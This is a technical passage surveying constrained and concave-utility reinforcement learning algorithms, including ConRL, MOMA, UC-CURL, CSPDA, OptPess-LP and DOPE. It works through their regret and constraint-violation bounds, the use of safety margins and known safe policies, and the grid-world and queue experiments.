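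Suppose the two-speed robot has one-step episodes, with the linear limit x ≤ 1/2 and ε = 0.05. Once it has tried each speed about 1,100 times, the bonus is 0.2 for both. The estimated cost of going fast with probability x is then x − 0.2, so the planner chooses x = 0.7. After about 160,000 tries at each speed, the bonus is 0.02 and the planner chooses x = 0.52. Every policy up to that point breaks the limit, by an amount that shrinks with the bonus. An optimistic learner approaches the limit from above, so Brantley and colleagues' warning that such a method must sometimes violate constraints to learn applies to ConRL even when it works as intended.

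### When a lower cost is not better

Subtracting the bonus from the costs is optimistic only if a lower cost always makes the constraint easier to satisfy. A convex g doesn't have to work like that. Suppose the robot has to keep pace with a conveyor belt, so its share of fast steps must stay between 0.4 and 0.6:

g(x) = |x − 1/2| − 0.1.

Going fast half the time is well within this limit. But with a bonus of 0.2, that policy's estimated cost is 0.3, so the planner would reject it. The planner would accept only policies with x between 0.6 and 0.8, nearly all of which break the true limit. A concave f that stops increasing at some point causes the same problem for rewards.

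For curved functions, ConRL therefore lets each reward and cost lie anywhere within b of its estimate, and the planner chooses the most favourable combination. It solves

maximise f(R̃) over policies and over rewards r in [r̂ − b, r̂ + b],
subject to g(C̃) ≤ 0 for at least one choice of costs c in [ĉ − b, ĉ + b],

where R̃ and C̃ are the policy's expected total reward and costs in the estimated model. In the conveyor example, the estimated cost of the policy x = 1/2 can now be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. That range includes 1/2, so the policy stays available. So does every other policy with x between 0.2 and 0.8, and the learner needs more data to rule out the bad ones.

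The planning problem remains convex. For a fixed occupancy measure ρ, the total reward can take any value between the sum of ρ × (r̂ − b) and the sum of ρ × (r̂ + b), and both bounds are linear in ρ. The program therefore needs only M + 1 extra variables, the total reward and the M total costs, each with a linear lower and upper bound. With 16 states, 4 actions and 30 steps, it has 1,920 unknowns besides these, and ConRL solves it again before every episode.

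### Why the errors shrink

The proof starts with the additive case and compares the learner with the benchmark, the best policy that satisfies the constraints. Let V*(s′) be the true expected total reward that the benchmark policy collects from state s′ to the end of the episode. A bonus is valid if

|r̂(s, a) − r(s, a) + Σ (p̂(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) V*(s′)| ≤ b(s, a)

for every state, action and step, and if the same holds for each cost. The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Since V* is a fixed function that does not depend on the data, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expectation, shows that ConRL's bonuses are valid in all episodes at once with probability at least 1 − ε.

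If the bonuses are valid, working backwards from the last step shows that the estimated model never understates the benchmark's reward and never overstates its costs. The benchmark therefore satisfies the constraints of the planning problem. ConRL's policy πₖ is the best solution of that problem, so its estimated reward R̃ₖ is at least the benchmark's true reward R*. Subtracting πₖ's true reward Rₖ from both sides gives

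R* − Rₖ ≤ R̃ₖ − Rₖ.

The left side involves a policy the learner doesn't know. The right side is only the model's error about the policy the agent is about to run, and running that policy produces data that reduce the error. The argument for costs is similar. Because πₖ meets every ceiling in the model, its true cost exceeds a ceiling by at most the model's error about that cost.

We can split that error into contributions from single steps, called Bellman errors. The Bellman error at a step is the error from using the estimated reward and transition probabilities for that step alone, while using the model's values for all later steps. The expected Bellman errors over an episode sum to exactly R̃ₖ − Rₖ.

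Constraints add a factor of √S to the bound on a single Bellman error. The error involves the model's value function for πₖ, which depends on the same data as p̂, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly. The usual workaround requires a policy that is optimal from every state, which a constrained problem may not have. Brantley and colleagues instead cover all possible value functions with a fine grid and prove the bound for every grid point at once. A value function is a list of S numbers, so the number of grid points grows exponentially with S. The bound contains the square root of the logarithm of that number, which is proportional to √S. Each Bellman error is then at most of order H² √(S / N(s, a)).

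The rest is counting. If the agent visits a state-action pair n times, its errors add up in proportion to 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which is about 2√n. There are kH steps in k episodes, and the total is largest when the agent spreads them evenly over the SA pairs, which gives a sum of order √(SAHk). Multiplying by H²√S and dividing by k gives the leading term of the bound,

H^2.5 · S · √A / √k.

With probability at least 1 − 3ε, this bounds both the averaged regret and the averaged violation, up to a constant and logarithmic factors. The full bound also has a term of order S^1.5 · A · H³ / k, which matters only early in training.

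Curved functions require two more steps. The first is to show that the benchmark still satisfies the constraints of the planning problem. This isn't obvious, because the planner uses p̂, under which the benchmark policy visits states in different proportions than it really would. Valid bonuses guarantee that each of the benchmark's true total costs lies between its estimated totals under ĉ − b and ĉ + b. If we raise the cost estimate gradually from the first to the second, the estimated total changes continuously, so at some point it equals the true total. Doing this for each cost gives a choice of costs under which g has its true value, which is at most zero. Brantley and colleagues describe this as a novel use of the mean-value theorem, though the property is usually called the intermediate value theorem.

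The second step uses the Lipschitz constant L to turn errors in the totals into errors in f and g:

f(R*) − f(Rₖ) ≤ L |R̃ₖ − Rₖ|

g(Cₖ) ≤ L × the sum over all M costs of |C̃ₖ − Cₖ|.

Compared with the additive case, the regret bound is therefore L times as large, and the violation bound is L · M times as large. The factor M appears because L here measures the change in g relative to the sum of the changes in all the costs.

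Brantley and colleagues state these bounds for the averaged regret and the averaged violation, after every episode k. Their proof also seems to bound the cancellation-free violation, with a total that grows like √k. The last inequality holds for each episode separately, and its right side is never negative, so it also bounds [g(Cₖ)]₊, and these bounds can be summed over episodes. Brantley and colleagues don't claim this result, but it would match what Efroni and colleagues proved for additive costs with a similar planner. It also fits the robot's behaviour, since the robot breaks the limit by a little less each time and doesn't alternate between slow and fast episodes.

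### How large the bound is

For a grid of 16 cells with 4 possible moves and 30-step episodes, the leading term is about 158,000/√k, ignoring constants and logarithms. Regret and violation per episode cannot exceed H = 30, so the bound is uninformative until it drops below 30, which happens when k exceeds H³S²A, or about 28 million episodes. It drops below 1 after about 25 billion episodes.

Including the logarithms makes the bound much larger. With one cost and ε = 0.05, it falls below 30 only after about 23 billion episodes, because the bonuses stay large for so long. After 10,000 episodes, the agent has visited each state-action pair about 4,700 times on average. The bonus for a pair with that many visits is still about 3.5, even though a single step can earn at most 1.

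These figures come from a corrected version of the theorem. The version that Brantley and colleagues published in 2020 had a smaller power of H, but a reader, Yufeng Zhang, found an error in the proof. The corrected bound establishes that regret and violation go to zero at a rate of 1/√k in every environment with finitely many states and actions. It holds for the worst environment of a given size, so a learner may do far better in a particular one.

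### Experiments in two grid worlds

Brantley and colleagues tested ConRL in two grid worlds with 30-step episodes, where a random action replaces the agent's choice 10% of the time. In Mars rover, the agent has to reach a goal without crashing into rocks, and after either outcome it stays in place for the rest of the episode. In Box, it has to push a box to a goal while keeping the box out of corners. The constraints limit crashes in Mars rover and time spent in corners in Box.

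Both of these costs are additive. Brantley and colleagues knew of no benchmark with truly convex constraints, so they used established ones for the linear case. The experiments therefore don't test the interval planner or anything else that ConRL adds for curved functions. They also replace the linear program with a heuristic that gives each cost a weight, solves the resulting unconstrained problem and adjusts the weight. One version of ConRL solves the unconstrained problem exactly. The other uses A2C, a standard algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error, on simulated episodes generated from the estimated model.

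The first two baselines were ApproPO (the method of Miryoosefi and colleagues) and RCPO, which also adjusts a weight on the cost. Both used A2C on real episodes. ApproPO needs a minimum reward to aim for, which Brantley and colleagues set to 0.3 in Mars rover and 0.1 in Box. Over ten runs per method, both versions of ConRL solved the tasks in far fewer episodes than the baselines and had substantially lower total costs during training.

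This is good evidence that ConRL learns quickly in small environments, but it doesn't isolate the effect of optimism. ConRL keeps a model of the environment and can plan in it any number of times, whereas the baselines have to learn from real episodes and were not designed to explore efficiently. A model-based learner without bonuses would have been a useful comparison.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the size of the theoretical bound. ConRL replans before each episode, so testing the bound in a 16-cell grid would take at least 28 million rounds of planning per run. The experiments almost certainly stopped long before that, in which case ConRL's good results came at a stage when the theorem guarantees nothing.

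### One long run without resets

The third baseline was TFW-UCRL2, an algorithm from *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning with Vectorial Feedback and Complex Objectives* (Cheung, 2019) designed for a single long run. It uses the slope of f at the average outcome so far as a temporary reward and follows a policy that is optimistic for that reward. It delays switching policies until the slope has changed by more than a set threshold.

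In this setting, the difficulty remains even when the agent knows the environment perfectly. Cheung proves this for the agent whose goal is equal shares of goods from different rooms. If it switches rooms at least T^α times in T steps, for some α between 0 and 1, travel alone causes average regret of order 1/T^(1−α). If it switches less often, it either has a loss of the same order or its outcomes are at some point unbalanced by order 1/T^α. At α = 1/2, both orders equal 1/√T, so no strategy can keep its regret below that order throughout.

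Unlike ConRL, the single-run setting also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other in finite expected time. A crashed rover that never moves again violates this assumption. To compare ConRL with TFW-UCRL2, Brantley and colleagues connected the final states of Mars rover back to the start. They also tried four weights for the cost in TFW-UCRL2's objective and kept the one with the highest reward among those that met the constraint. ConRL still found a solution in far fewer episodes and at much lower cost. Box had too many states for TFW-UCRL2 to be computationally feasible.

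These results suggest that TFW-UCRL2 is a poor choice when resets are available. They don't show how it compares in the continuous tasks it was made for. The two methods' theoretical bounds depend on the number of states, S, in a similar way. According to Brantley and colleagues, Cheung's bound grows like √S if each action can lead to only a few states, and like S otherwise.

### A faster rate from aiming at a target set

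*Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL* (Yu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) improves on ConRL's bound for curved functions. Its algorithm, MOMA, treats each episode's outcome as a list of q numbers, such as one reward and q − 1 costs, and steers the average of these lists towards a convex target set. The general version also handles opponents whose behaviour may change. Without opponents, MOMA can at the same time minimise a convex function of the average, which is equivalent to maximising a concave one.

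In each episode, MOMA uses a weighted sum of all the quantities as an ordinary reward, finds an optimistic policy for it by working backwards from the last step, and then updates the weights. If a quantity that should stay low has exceeded its target, its weight rises and the next policy accumulates less of it. A second set of weights follows the slope of the function to be minimised. MOMA needs only about S²AH basic operations per episode to plan, and it never solves a convex program over all states, actions and steps.

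This design also removes most of the √S penalty. Once the weights are fixed, the problem has no constraints, so it has a policy that is optimal from every state. The value functions that the proof has to cover then depend only on the q weights, and a grid over q numbers is much smaller than a grid over S numbers. With high probability, the distance between the average outcome and the target set after K episodes is at most of order

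√(min{q, S} · q · H³ · S · A / K).

The table shows what this means for the same grid with one reward and one cost. As before, it ignores constants and logarithms, so the ratios between rows are more meaningful than the individual values.

| Bound | Leading term | Episodes until it falls below 30 |
|---|---|---|
| ConRL, as published in 2020 | H^1.5 · S · √A / √k | 30,720 |
| ConRL, corrected | H^2.5 · S · √A / √k | 27,648,000 |
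| MOMA, distance to the target set | 2 · H^1.5 · √(SA) / √k | 7,680 |
| Lower bound for any learner | H^1.5 · √(SA) / √k | 1,920 |

Yu and colleagues compared MOMA with the uncorrected version of ConRL, so MOMA's real advantage is larger than they reported. The lower bound, from earlier work, shows that MOMA's dependence on S, A, H and K can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors when q is at most S. This lower bound applies to environments whose transition probabilities may differ from step to step, which MOMA allows. ConRL assumes they are the same at every step, which should make learning easier, so its bound is probably even further from the best possible than the table suggests.

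MOMA's guarantee on the objective also requires that the set of average outcomes policies can achieve meet the target set at a definite angle rather than merely graze it. If the two sets nearly graze, an outcome can be very close to the target set and still far from every achievable outcome inside it. The learner could then improve the objective a lot with only a tiny measured violation. The regret bound is therefore the distance bound multiplied by 2/sin(180° − α), where α is the largest angle between the outward directions of the two sets where their boundaries meet. For α = 170°, this factor is about 11.5.

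MOMA can handle a target that no policy can reach, whereas ConRL's guarantees assume that some policy satisfies the constraints. MOMA's bound on the final distance to the target grows by exactly the distance between the target and the nearest achievable average, and the algorithm doesn't require this distance as an input.

MOMA's distance bound applies to the outcomes that actually occur, whereas ConRL's bounds apply to expected outcomes. But MOMA's bound covers only the average outcome over all episodes, a drawback that comes with its faster rate. With fixed weights, its planner picks a single best action in each state rather than randomising. In one-step episodes, the two-speed robot would therefore go either slow or fast with certainty, and its average could approach 1/2 only by switching between the two across episodes. About half of its episodes would break the limit by the full 3/4,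 however long it trained. Each of ConRL's policies for the same robot comes closer to x = 1/2 as the bonus shrinks.

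## How can the average violation be brought to zero?

ConRL and MOMA plan right up to the limit, so errors in their estimates can push the average over it. The excess shrinks like 1/√k but may never reach zero. The usual remedy is tightening, or planning against a stricter limit than the true one. Planning then requires g ≤ −ε instead of g ≤ 0, where ε is a small margin. (Earlier formulas used ε for a probability of failure.) Estimation errors now push the average over the true limit only if they exceed the margin. The margin somewhat reduces utility, and the theory mainly has to show that this loss is small.

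### What a margin costs

A tighter limit rules out some policies that the true limit allows, often including the best one. Agarwal and colleagues bound the loss with a short argument. Let ρ* be the occupancy measure of the best policy within the true limit, and ρ° that of any strictly safe policy, with g ≤ −δ. If ε is at most δ, we can mix the two:

ρ = (1 − ε/δ) ρ* + (ε/δ) ρ°.

The polytope of occupancy measures contains every mixture of its points, so some policy has this one. Expected costs are linear in ρ and g is convex, so the value of g for the mixture is at most

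(1 − ε/δ) × 0 + (ε/δ) × (−δ) = −ε.

The mixture therefore satisfies the tighter limit. Two distributions can differ by at most 2 when we add up the absolute differences of their entries, so ρ differs from ρ* by at most 2ε/δ. With rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward changes by no more than that, and f by no more than L times as much. The best policy under the tighter limit is at least as good as the mixture, so tightening costs at most

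2Lε/δ.

For this, ρ° only has to exist. The learner doesn't need to know it, because the planner searches all the policies that meet the tighter limit.

For the two-speed robot, take ε = 0.05. The best policy is x = 1/2, and always going slow is strictly safe with δ = 1/4, so the safe policy gets a weight of 0.2. The mixture is x = 0.4, with f = 0.64 and g = −0.09, which is further below zero than the required margin of 0.05. The best policy under the tightened constraint has x² = 0.2, so x = 0.447 and f = 0.694. The actual loss is therefore 0.056, while the lemma's bound is 2 × 2 × 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.8, which is more than the value of the best policy.

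Much of the gap comes from using L, the steepest slope of f anywhere. Concavity alone gives a better bound, because the mixture's value is at least the weighted average of the two policies' values. The loss is then at most ε/δ times the difference between those values, or 0.15 for the robot. For very small margins, the robot's true loss is close to ε, since f and g both have slope 1 at x = 1/2. All these bounds are proportional to ε, so a learner's loss shrinks to zero as its margin does.

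### Planning in epochs

Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm, UC-CURL, combines tightening with optimism. It applies to a single long run without resets, where R and C are the long-run average reward and costs per step. The agent knows the reward and costs of every action in every state, so it only has to learn the transition probabilities.

The run consists of epochs, and the policy stays fixed within each one. At the start of an epoch, UC-CURL computes the observed transition frequencies p̂(s′ | s, a) and puts a band around them whose width shrinks like 1/√N(s, a), where N(s, a) is the number of visits so far. It then solves

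maximise f(R) subject to g(C) ≤ −ε

over all policies and all transition probabilities within the band. The agent follows the resulting policy until its visits to some state-action pair in this epoch equal all its earlier visits to that pair. Then the epoch ends, and UC-CURL updates the frequencies, the band and the margin.

Each doubling of a state-action pair's count takes longer than the last, so the number of epochs grows only with the logarithm of the run's length. With 10 states, 4 actions and a million steps, there are at most about 800 epochs. Having few epochs matters in a run without resets, because the agent needs time after each policy change to settle into the new policy's long-run behaviour.

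Searching over policies and transition probabilities together is not convex in ρ(s, a) and p(s′ | s, a), because the problem multiplies these two unknowns. The standard trick is to treat their product as a single unknown q(s, a, s′), the share of steps on which the agent takes action a in state s and moves to s′. The problem is convex in q, but it has S²A unknowns instead of SA (400 instead of 40 in the example).

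Agarwal and colleagues also give a version based on posterior sampling that needs less computation. It draws one plausible set of transition probabilities at random and plans for that one, so it doesn't have to solve the larger problem. But its regret bound is looser and holds only on average over a prior distribution of environments.

### How fast the margin should shrink

UC-CURL sets the margin at the start of each epoch to

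ε = K √(ln t / t),

where t is the current step and K is a constant that the designer chooses. (K is not a number of episodes here, since the run has none.)

The reason for this schedule is that estimation errors accumulate at a similar rate. After n visits to a state-action pair, the error in its estimated transition probabilities is of order 1/√n, and these errors add up to order √(T ln T) over T steps. The margins have to add up to at least as much. The table compares four schedules, assuming the total error is exactly √(T ln T), which is about 3,700 after a million steps. Its last column gives the average margin, which for the robot is roughly the utility lost per step.

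| Margin at step t | Sum over a million steps | Covers the errors? | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 14 | No | 0.00001 |
| √(ln t / t) | 6,800 | Yes | 0.007 |
| 1/t^(1/4) | 42,000 | Yes | 0.042 |
| 0.1 throughout | 100,000 | Yes | 0.1 |

A margin of 1/t adds almost no regret, but the total violation still grows like √T. A margin of 1/t^(1/4) eliminates the violation, but regret then falls only as fast as the margin, so halving the regret takes a run 16 times as long. With a constant margin, the agent never approaches the best policy. The schedule in the second row is large enough to offset the errors, and regret still falls like 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors.

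The constant K also matters, even when there is nothing to learn. The robot has one state and knows its costs, so its only source of error is its random choice of speed. If it aimed at exactly x = 1/2 for 10,000 steps, its actual share of fast steps would have a standard deviation of 0.005 and would end above the limit in about half of all runs. If the robot updates its margin at every step with K = 0.1, the margin averages about 0.005, and roughly one run in seven still ends above the limit. With K = 0.4, the average share is about four standard deviations below 1/2, so violations at the end of a run are very rare, and the loss of utility is about 0.02. With K = 1, the average share is more than ten standard deviations below 1/2, and the loss rises to about 0.06 with almost no further gain in safety.

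### The guarantee for one long run

With a suitable K, Theorem 1 of Agarwal and colleagues guarantees with high probability that UC-CURL has zero violation, measured by applying g to the average of the costs that the agent actually incurs over the run. Apart from logarithms and the number of costs, the leading term of its regret bound is of order

L · T_M · S · √A / (δ √T),

where T_M measures how long the agent can take to get from one state to another under the slowest policy.

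Each epoch's plan satisfies the constraint with margin ε, meaning g ≤ −ε. By Jensen's inequality, g of the average planned cost is then at most minus the average margin. The actual average cost differs from the planned one because the model is wrong, behaviour takes time to settle after a policy change, and outcomes are random. Under the Lipschitz assumption, this difference changes g by at most L times its size. If K is large enough, the average margin exceeds this change, so g of the actual average cost is at most zero.

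For the objective, optimism works as it did in ConRL. The true transition probabilities are very likely to lie within the band, so the planned value is at least that of the best policy under the tighter limit. By the mixing argument, that policy's value is within 2Lε/δ of the benchmark. A Bellman-error analysis then bounds the difference between planned and actual reward. Agarwal and colleagues adapted this analysis to endless runs because it also works for randomised policies, which constrained problems often require.

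The regret bound has a second term for the time behaviour takes to settle. In the preprint's statement of the theorem, this term is not divided by T, so the bound would never go to zero. The proof in the appendix does divide it by T, so the theorem statement almost certainly has a misprint. Another line of the proof omits the constant K when adding up the regret from tightening. This doesn't affect the 1/√T rate, but K depends on L, T_M, S and A, so the printed dependence on those quantities is less reliable.

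Two of the assumptions limit where the theorem applies. The first is that the environment is ergodic, meaning that under any policy, the agent keeps returning to every state and its long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it started. This is stricter than Cheung's assumption, because every state must be reachable from every other even under the worst policy. The theorem therefore doesn't cover environments where irreversible accidents can happen, though preventing such accidents is often the main reason for having constraints during training.

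The second is that the agent knows the rewards and costs in advance. This suits a vehicle that is given the penalty for a collision and only has to learn how its steering responds, but not a robot that has to discover which surfaces wear out its wheels. ConRL solves a harder problem in this respect, because it estimates rewards and costs along with the transitions.

The designer also has to choose K without knowing the environment, even though the value of K in the theorem grows with T_M. If K is too small, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too large, no policy can meet the tighter limit early in the run, when ε exceeds δ.

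### A test on a queue

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on a single-server queue with limited capacity. The state is the number of customers waiting. At each step, the agent chooses the probability of finishing a customer's service and the probability of admitting a new customer. Reward is higher when the queue is shorter, and the two constraints apply to service and inflow.

The experiment used 100 independent simulated runs of 100,000 steps each and varied K. As the theory predicts, a larger K keeps the agent further inside the limits while it learns, but its reward approaches the optimum more slowly. This is probably the experiment's most useful result for practitioners, because they can tune K by trial in a simulator.

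But the objective is the average reward, which is linear, so the test only shows that tightening works in an ordinary constrained MDP. It doesn't show how the method performs when f is curved, and it provides little evidence about the value of K in the theorem. Ignoring constants, the theorem requires a K of about 200 for an environment with 10 states, 4 actions, L = 1 and T_M = 10. After 100,000 steps the margin would still be about 2, but the average of a cost between 0 and 1 can be at most 1 below its limit. Any K that gives useful results in a run of this length must be far smaller.

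### Budgets that must not run out

Brantley and colleagues apply the same idea to fixed budgets that the learner's actual consumption must respect. In what they call the knapsack setting, rewards and costs are additive and each resource has a total budget for all k episodes. The strictly safe policy here is to take a "null action", which is available at the start of any episode and earns and consumes nothing for that episode. For example, an advertiser could show no advertisements that day.

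The algorithm is ConRL with a smaller allowance. The planner may use only (1 − θ)B/k of a resource per episode instead of B/k, where B is the budget for that resource. The tightened problem always has a solution, because the learner can follow the best policy with probability 1 − θ and take the null action otherwise. This is the earlier mixing argument, with always taking the null action as the safe policy. Its margin is the entire allowance because the null action uses no resources.

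To choose θ, let G be a bound on ConRL's total regret and total overspending over all k episodes, and let B now be the smallest of the budgets. Brantley and colleagues set θ = G/B, so the planner leaves an amount G of the smallest budget unspent, which is exactly what ConRL might overspend. If B is larger than G, the learner stays within every budget with high probability and its average regret per episode is at most

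2HG / B.

Half of this bound accounts for the reserve. The mixture gives up a share θ of the best policy's reward, and that reward is at most H, so the loss is at most HG/B. The other half covers ConRL's ordinary regret of G/k per episode. This is also at most HG/B, because the theorem only considers budgets of at most kH; a larger budget could never run out.

G grows like √k, so the smallest budget must grow at least that fast. Cheung's method for a single long run needs a budget of order k^(2/3). At a million episodes, ignoring constants, √k is 1,000 and k^(2/3) is 10,000, although Brantley and colleagues caution that the two settings are not directly comparable.

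The constants are a problem here too. A budget must be larger than G for the theorem to apply and smaller than kH to matter. In the 16-cell grid, no budget meets both conditions until ConRL's bound becomes informative, which takes about 28 million episodes even ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem guarantees nothing for shorter runs, although the same precaution may well work with a much smaller reserve.

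The budget guarantee is stronger than UC-CURL's in one respect. Because consumption is never negative, a total that is within the budget at the end was also within it at every earlier moment. UC-CURL's average can start above the limit and come down later.

The regret bound also holds against strategies that adjust to the remaining budget and never overspend. The benchmark is a single policy that meets the budget in expectation, and Brantley and colleagues prove that even the best of these strategies earns no more than this benchmark.

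### Tightening without a model of the environment

UC-CURL and ConRL keep a table of estimated transition probabilities and solve an optimisation problem each time they replan. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) presents CSPDA, an algorithm that does neither. CSPDA seeks the occupancy measure d that maximises a concave objective in the discounted problem, under the tighter limit g(d) ≤ −κ, where κ is the margin.

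CSPDA is a primal-dual method, which penalizes violations of each condition instead of enforcing the conditions directly. The penalties are weighted by multipliers, with one set for the constraints and another for the balance equations that every occupancy measure satisfies. In each round, the method takes a sample, moves d in the direction that improves the objective minus the penalties, and then updates the multipliers. If d breaks a limit, the multiplier for that limit rises. A single sample, made up of a starting state, a state-action pair and the state that follows it, is enough for an unbiased estimate of the direction in which to move.

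The table d is only guaranteed to contain probabilities that sum to 1. Lagrange multipliers push it towards satisfying the balance equations, but it may never satisfy them exactly, in which case no policy has d as its occupancy measure. Normalising d in each state still gives a policy, but that policy's occupancy measure will differ somewhat from d and could break a limit that d satisfies. Bai and colleagues therefore need an additional proof that the policy itself has zero violation.

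To come within η of the best value, CSPDA needs a number of samples of order

S · A / (δ² (1 − γ)⁶ η²),

up to logarithms. A lower bound that Bai and colleagues cite from earlier work has (1 − γ)⁵ in place of (1 − γ)⁶ and is otherwise the same, so with γ = 0.9 CSPDA is within a factor of about ten of the best possible. The only earlier model-free method with zero violation in their comparison, Triple-Q, handles additive rewards and costs and needs a number of samples proportional to 1/η⁵. Halving η multiplies that number by 32, compared with 4 for CSPDA.

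Part of this improvement comes from assuming access to a generative model, which Triple-Q does not need. A generative model is a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and action. This is a strong assumption because an agent in the real world can only try actions in its current state. CSPDA also makes the familiar assumptions that f and g are Lipschitz in the occupancy measure and that some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin larger than κ. Entropy is not Lipschitz, so Bai and colleagues add a small constant inside the logarithm, as Hazan and colleagues did.

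The generative model also changes what "zero violation" refers to. CSPDA's guarantee covers the final policy, and the algorithm collects its samples without running a sequence of policies that must each meet a limit. This is adequate if all the training takes place in a simulator and only the final policy controls a machine. The same holds for tightening combined with policy gradients, as in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal, 2023), if the gradients come from simulated experience. An agent that trains on the machine itself needs at least a guarantee like UC-CURL's, which covers the costs the agent incurs while it learns.

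## What does it take for every policy that is run to be safe?

UC-CURL can break a limit early in a run and make up for it later. Every-policy safety rules this out because it applies to every episode, including the first. The learner has no data before the first episode, so anything it knows about safety then must come from another source.

### Why the learner needs a known safe policy

Suppose a robot has two unmarked buttons, A and B. One makes it go fast, at a cost of 1, and the other makes it go slow, at no cost. Each episode is a single press, and the expected cost may not exceed 1/4. The fast button is A in one possible environment and B in the other.

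If the robot's first policy presses A with probability p, its expected cost is p in one environment and 1 − p in the other. These add up to 1, so they can't both be at most 1/4, and every first policy is unsafe in at least one environment. If the algorithm picks the first policy at random, the chances that it is unsafe in the two environments add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 1/2. Therefore no algorithm can guarantee, with probability above 1/2 in both environments, that it runs only safe policies.

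The Slater condition holds in both environments, since always pressing the slow button satisfies the limit with a margin of 1/4. So it isn't enough for a strictly safe policy to exist. The learner has to know one, or at least a policy that is safe in every environment it considers possible. With a limit of 1/2, choosing between the buttons by a fair coin toss would be such a policy. In practice, the known policy is usually a cautious controller that an engineer designed by hand. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule-based driving controller that puts avoiding collisions first and keeps to strict speed limits.

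How much the robot can explore also depends on how far the known policy's cost is below the limit of 1/4. If the robot knows that A is the slow button, it can press B in a quarter of episodes from the start, since B's cost is at most 1. If its only known policy has a cost of 0.2, it can press B in only 1 of 16 episodes, and if that cost is exactly 1/4, it can't explore at all.

### Optimistic rewards and pessimistic costs

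Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, developed an algorithm, OptPess-LP, that starts from a known safe policy π⁰ and gradually moves away from it. The expected total cost of π⁰, c⁰, is below the limit τ by δ₀ = τ − c⁰. Rewards and costs are additive, and the learner must estimate them along with the transition probabilities.

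The learner computes an uncertainty β for each state, action and step, which shrinks like 1/√N after N visits. It then uses

pessimistic cost = ĉ + (1 + HS) β,

optimistic reward = r̂ + (1 + HS)(1 + 4H/δ₀) β.

The term HS covers errors in the transition probabilities. It includes the factor H for the same reason as ConRL's bonus does, and the factor S because each of the S next-state probabilities may be off by β.

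Before each episode, OptPess-LP computes the pessimistic cost of π⁰. If this is at least halfway from c⁰ to τ, the agent runs π⁰. Otherwise, a linear program finds the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most τ.

With high probability, the pessimistic cost is at least the true cost for every policy in every episode, so any policy that passes the test is safe. The cost of OptPess-LP's policies therefore approaches the limit from below, whereas the cost of ConRL's policies approaches it from above.

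The regret is harder to bound. ConRL's proof relied on the benchmark policy being available to the planner, but here the benchmark may fail the pessimistic test. Liu and colleagues therefore consider a mixture of the benchmark and π⁰. If u is the uncertainty about the benchmark's total cost, its pessimistic cost is at most τ + 2u. Once the agent has stopped relying on π⁰ alone, the pessimistic cost of π⁰ is below τ − δ₀/2. A mixture that follows π⁰ with probability α passes the test if

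(1 − α) × 2u ≤ α × δ₀/2.

Choosing α to make the two sides equal lowers the reward by at most αH = (1 − α) × 4Hu/δ₀. The term 4H/δ₀ in the reward bonus is just large enough to offset this loss, so the planner's optimistic value is still at least the benchmark's true reward. The rest of the proof resembles ConRL's.

With high probability, OptPess-LP has zero violation and a regret over K episodes of order

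H³ √(S³AK) / δ₀,

up to logarithms and a term that hardly grows with K. By Liu and colleagues' comparison, this is H/δ₀ times the bound for the optimistic planners of Efroni and colleagues, whose violation grows like √K. An earlier method with zero violation assumed known transition probabilities, and its regret grew like T^(3/4) over T steps.

The additional term can be very large, because the agent may have to run π⁰ for a long time before it can try anything else. This waiting period is bounded by a number of episodes of order H⁴S³A / min(δ₀, δ₀²). For the grid with 16 cells, 4 moves and 30 steps, the bound is about 4.4 billion episodes when the margin is 3, ignoring constants and logarithms.

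### A shorter wait with DOPE

*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) reduced the regret bound by a factor of √S, to H³S√(AK)/δ₀. Its bound on the wait is of order H⁴S²A/δ₀², or about 92 million episodes for the same grid.

Like UC-CURL, DOPE plans with the most favourable transition probabilities within a band around the observed frequencies. This could make an unsafe policy look safe, so the cost penalty must also cover the largest amount by which the policy's true cost can exceed its cost in the chosen model.

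The band is narrower than in OptPess-LP because its width depends on the variance. For a next state with probability p, the width is roughly proportional to √(p(1 − p)/N). With 16 equally likely next states, the widths add up to about 3.9/√N, compared with 16/√N if each were 1/√N. In general, the sum over S next states is at most √S/√N instead of S/√N. The narrower band seems to account for the whole improvement in the regret bound, although Bura and colleagues emphasise the optimism about the model.

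They also compared the algorithms in simulation. In one task, a device streams media from a wireless base station, and the goal is to keep its buffer from running empty. At each of 10 steps, the device uses either a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, or a slow one, which delivers a packet with probability 0.1. It may use the fast service for at most half of the steps in expectation. The known safe policy was the best policy for a limit one-fifth as high.

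Averaged over 20 runs, DOPE and OptPess-LP never exceeded the limit, even when violations were measured without cancellation, while an optimistic planner from Efroni and colleagues exceeded it substantially. DOPE's regret grew linearly at first, then slowed to roughly √K growth. By then, OptPess-LP had not explored enough to improve on the safe policy. The results were similar in an environment with three states. Starting DOPE from a less cautious safe policy reduced its regret slightly.

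Bura and colleagues ran each algorithm with its original confidence intervals, so OptPess-LP's slow start may partly be due to its loose theoretical constants. Tuning the penalties could probably let it leave the safe policy much sooner, but the formal guarantee would no longer hold. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the narrower band from that of the additional optimism.

### Large state spaces

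A linear program with a variable for every state is impractical when there are millions of states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends every-policy safety to linear MDPs. In a linear MDP, D known features describe each state-action pair, and the transition probabilities, rewards and costs are linear in these features.

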